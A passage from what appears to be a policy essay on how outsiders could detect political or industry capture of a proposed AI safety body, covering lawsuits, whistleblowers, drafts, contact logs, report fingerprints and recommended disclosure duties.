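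| 4. Delayed or altered reports | Reports that embarrass favoured companies take longer or lose their conclusions | Serious findings need more checking |
| 5. Whistleblower accounts | An employee describes an improper instruction | The employee has a grievance or knows only part of the story |
| 6. Dissents | A board member objects that colleagues gave in to pressure | The member lost a fair argument |
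| 7. Removals | Leaders leave soon after defying an official | They performed badly or wanted another job |
| 8. Budget changes | Cuts fall on the team behind an unwelcome finding | The body was saving money everywhere |

Lawsuits provide the strongest evidence because people usually wrote the documents without expecting outsiders to read them, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. This evidence is hard to get because a body under pressure may not sue, and a judge may dismiss an outsider's case before either side has to hand over its documents. An official investigation can get similar records, as the SEC's inquiry into NASD did.

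Drafts and contact logs are much more useful together, because readers can then see what changed between drafts and who spoke to the authors in between. A Freedom of Information Act request may produce some of the supervisor's copies. But the Act covers government agencies, not private bodies such as FINRA, and it lets agencies withhold much of their internal deliberation.

Evidence from whistleblowers varies most in value. A whistleblower who gives their name and has kept a copy of the instruction could be nearly as useful as a lawsuit. Anonymous sources told *Wired* why NIST shelved its AI documents. Their accounts are weaker evidence, but they gave other reporters something specific to look for.

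Removals and budgets are easy to observe but have many ordinary causes. They are more informative when a draft or message connects them to a particular dispute.

### Has somebody buried a finding?

Evidence of censorship has to show what the body would have published without official pressure. The best evidence is the body's finished report together with the published version, because comparing them would show whether anything besides dangerous details was removed.

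Publication delays are harder to judge. Suppose a body takes an average of 20 days to publish reports about companies the government dislikes and 90 days to publish reports about companies it likes. The gap could reflect political control, but the slower reports might also have contained more dangerous material that experts had to remove. A fair comparison would use only reports that needed similar security checks.

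A body can make later tampering easier to detect by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report on the day it is finished. The fingerprint is a short string of characters, generated by standard software, that reveals nothing about the report's contents but changes if even one word is altered. When the body eventually releases the report, anyone can use the fingerprint to check whether it is the original version, though not to find out who changed it or why. The fingerprint also proves that the report exists, so the body can't easily deny writing it.

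None of this helps if nobody ran the test. An official could protect Alder by persuading the body to study a different company's model, and staff might avoid Alder's model without being asked. To detect this, outsiders would need to know which tests the body had planned and then cancelled.

### What an AI safety body should disclose

SAFA's founders could write disclosure duties into its charter. Stan and The Straits Times both report that the planned body is modelled on FINRA. If SAFA published only what FINRA does, its public record would omit the drafting stage, where pressure is hardest to see. 李 reports that an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organisations necessarily solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body. Regular disclosure would give outsiders some way to judge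 whether SAFA was more than such a response.

An AI safety body, with or without a supervisor, should publish:

- its yearly plan of tests, and the reason for cancelling any of them;
- every draft rule that officials or member companies saw, once the board has adopted or dropped the rule;
- a log of every contact with officials or companies about a pending rule, test or report, including contacts that changed nothing;
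- each board member's vote and any written dissent;
- the budget it asked for and the budget it got, with reasons for vetoed candidates and early departures;
- the date it finished each report, the date it published it, who asked for changes, and what kind of information it removed.

Some of these duties resemble those of American agencies. McCubbins notes that agencies must announce proposals, invite comments, connect their decisions to the evidence and record each member's final vote. He adds that these rules help politicians control agencies by warning them early enough to object. An AI body that published its drafts immediately would give its supervisor the same chance to object, which is a good reason to wait until the board has decided. The body would also have to set a date for dropping inactive drafts, because otherwise it could keep an embarrassing one secret by never deciding on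 it.

A log that only the body keeps may be incomplete. If the supervising agency also had to keep a log, auditors could compare the two and ask about calls that appeared in only one. People could still talk without recording it, so whistleblowers who report unlogged conversations would need protection.

Disclosure could also make engineers less candid about a weak test, which is the concern behind INPO's confidentiality. The log could therefore record the date, participants, subject and any request for a change, rather than the whole conversation. For dangerous findings, the body could give the unedited report to a judge or another reviewer whom neither the supervisor nor the member companies can dismiss.

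### What would count against control?

The clearest evidence against control would be a dispute with the government that the body won and survived. The Law Society of British Columbia kept its position after suing its own government, and Britain's General Medical Council kept using a power that ministers had promised to abolish. An AI body could provide similar evidence by failing a model the president wanted released, publishing the result on time, and then keeping its budget and leaders.

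A dispute over something trivial would be much weaker evidence of independence, because a supervisor might welcome a small public defeat if it made an obedient body look independent. The dispute should therefore concern something the supervisor cared about, and the supervisor should have had the power to punish the body for opposing it.

Several pieces of less dramatic evidence can also together reduce suspicion. Under the invented probabilities above, a 20% suspicion of control would fall to about 2% if a body kept three unrelated drafts despite officials' private objections. The suspicion should also fall if the drafts showed that the body had made a change before any official called, or if its decisions stayed much the same under a new supervisor with different views. Similar treatment of favoured and disfavoured companies would also be good evidence of independence, provided that the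 body had tested both equally thoroughly.

A body that resists officials may still be obeying its members. If the three objections came from officials who wanted a stricter hospital test, and every large developer opposed one, the body's refusals would be evidence against government control but would strengthen the case that developers had captured it.
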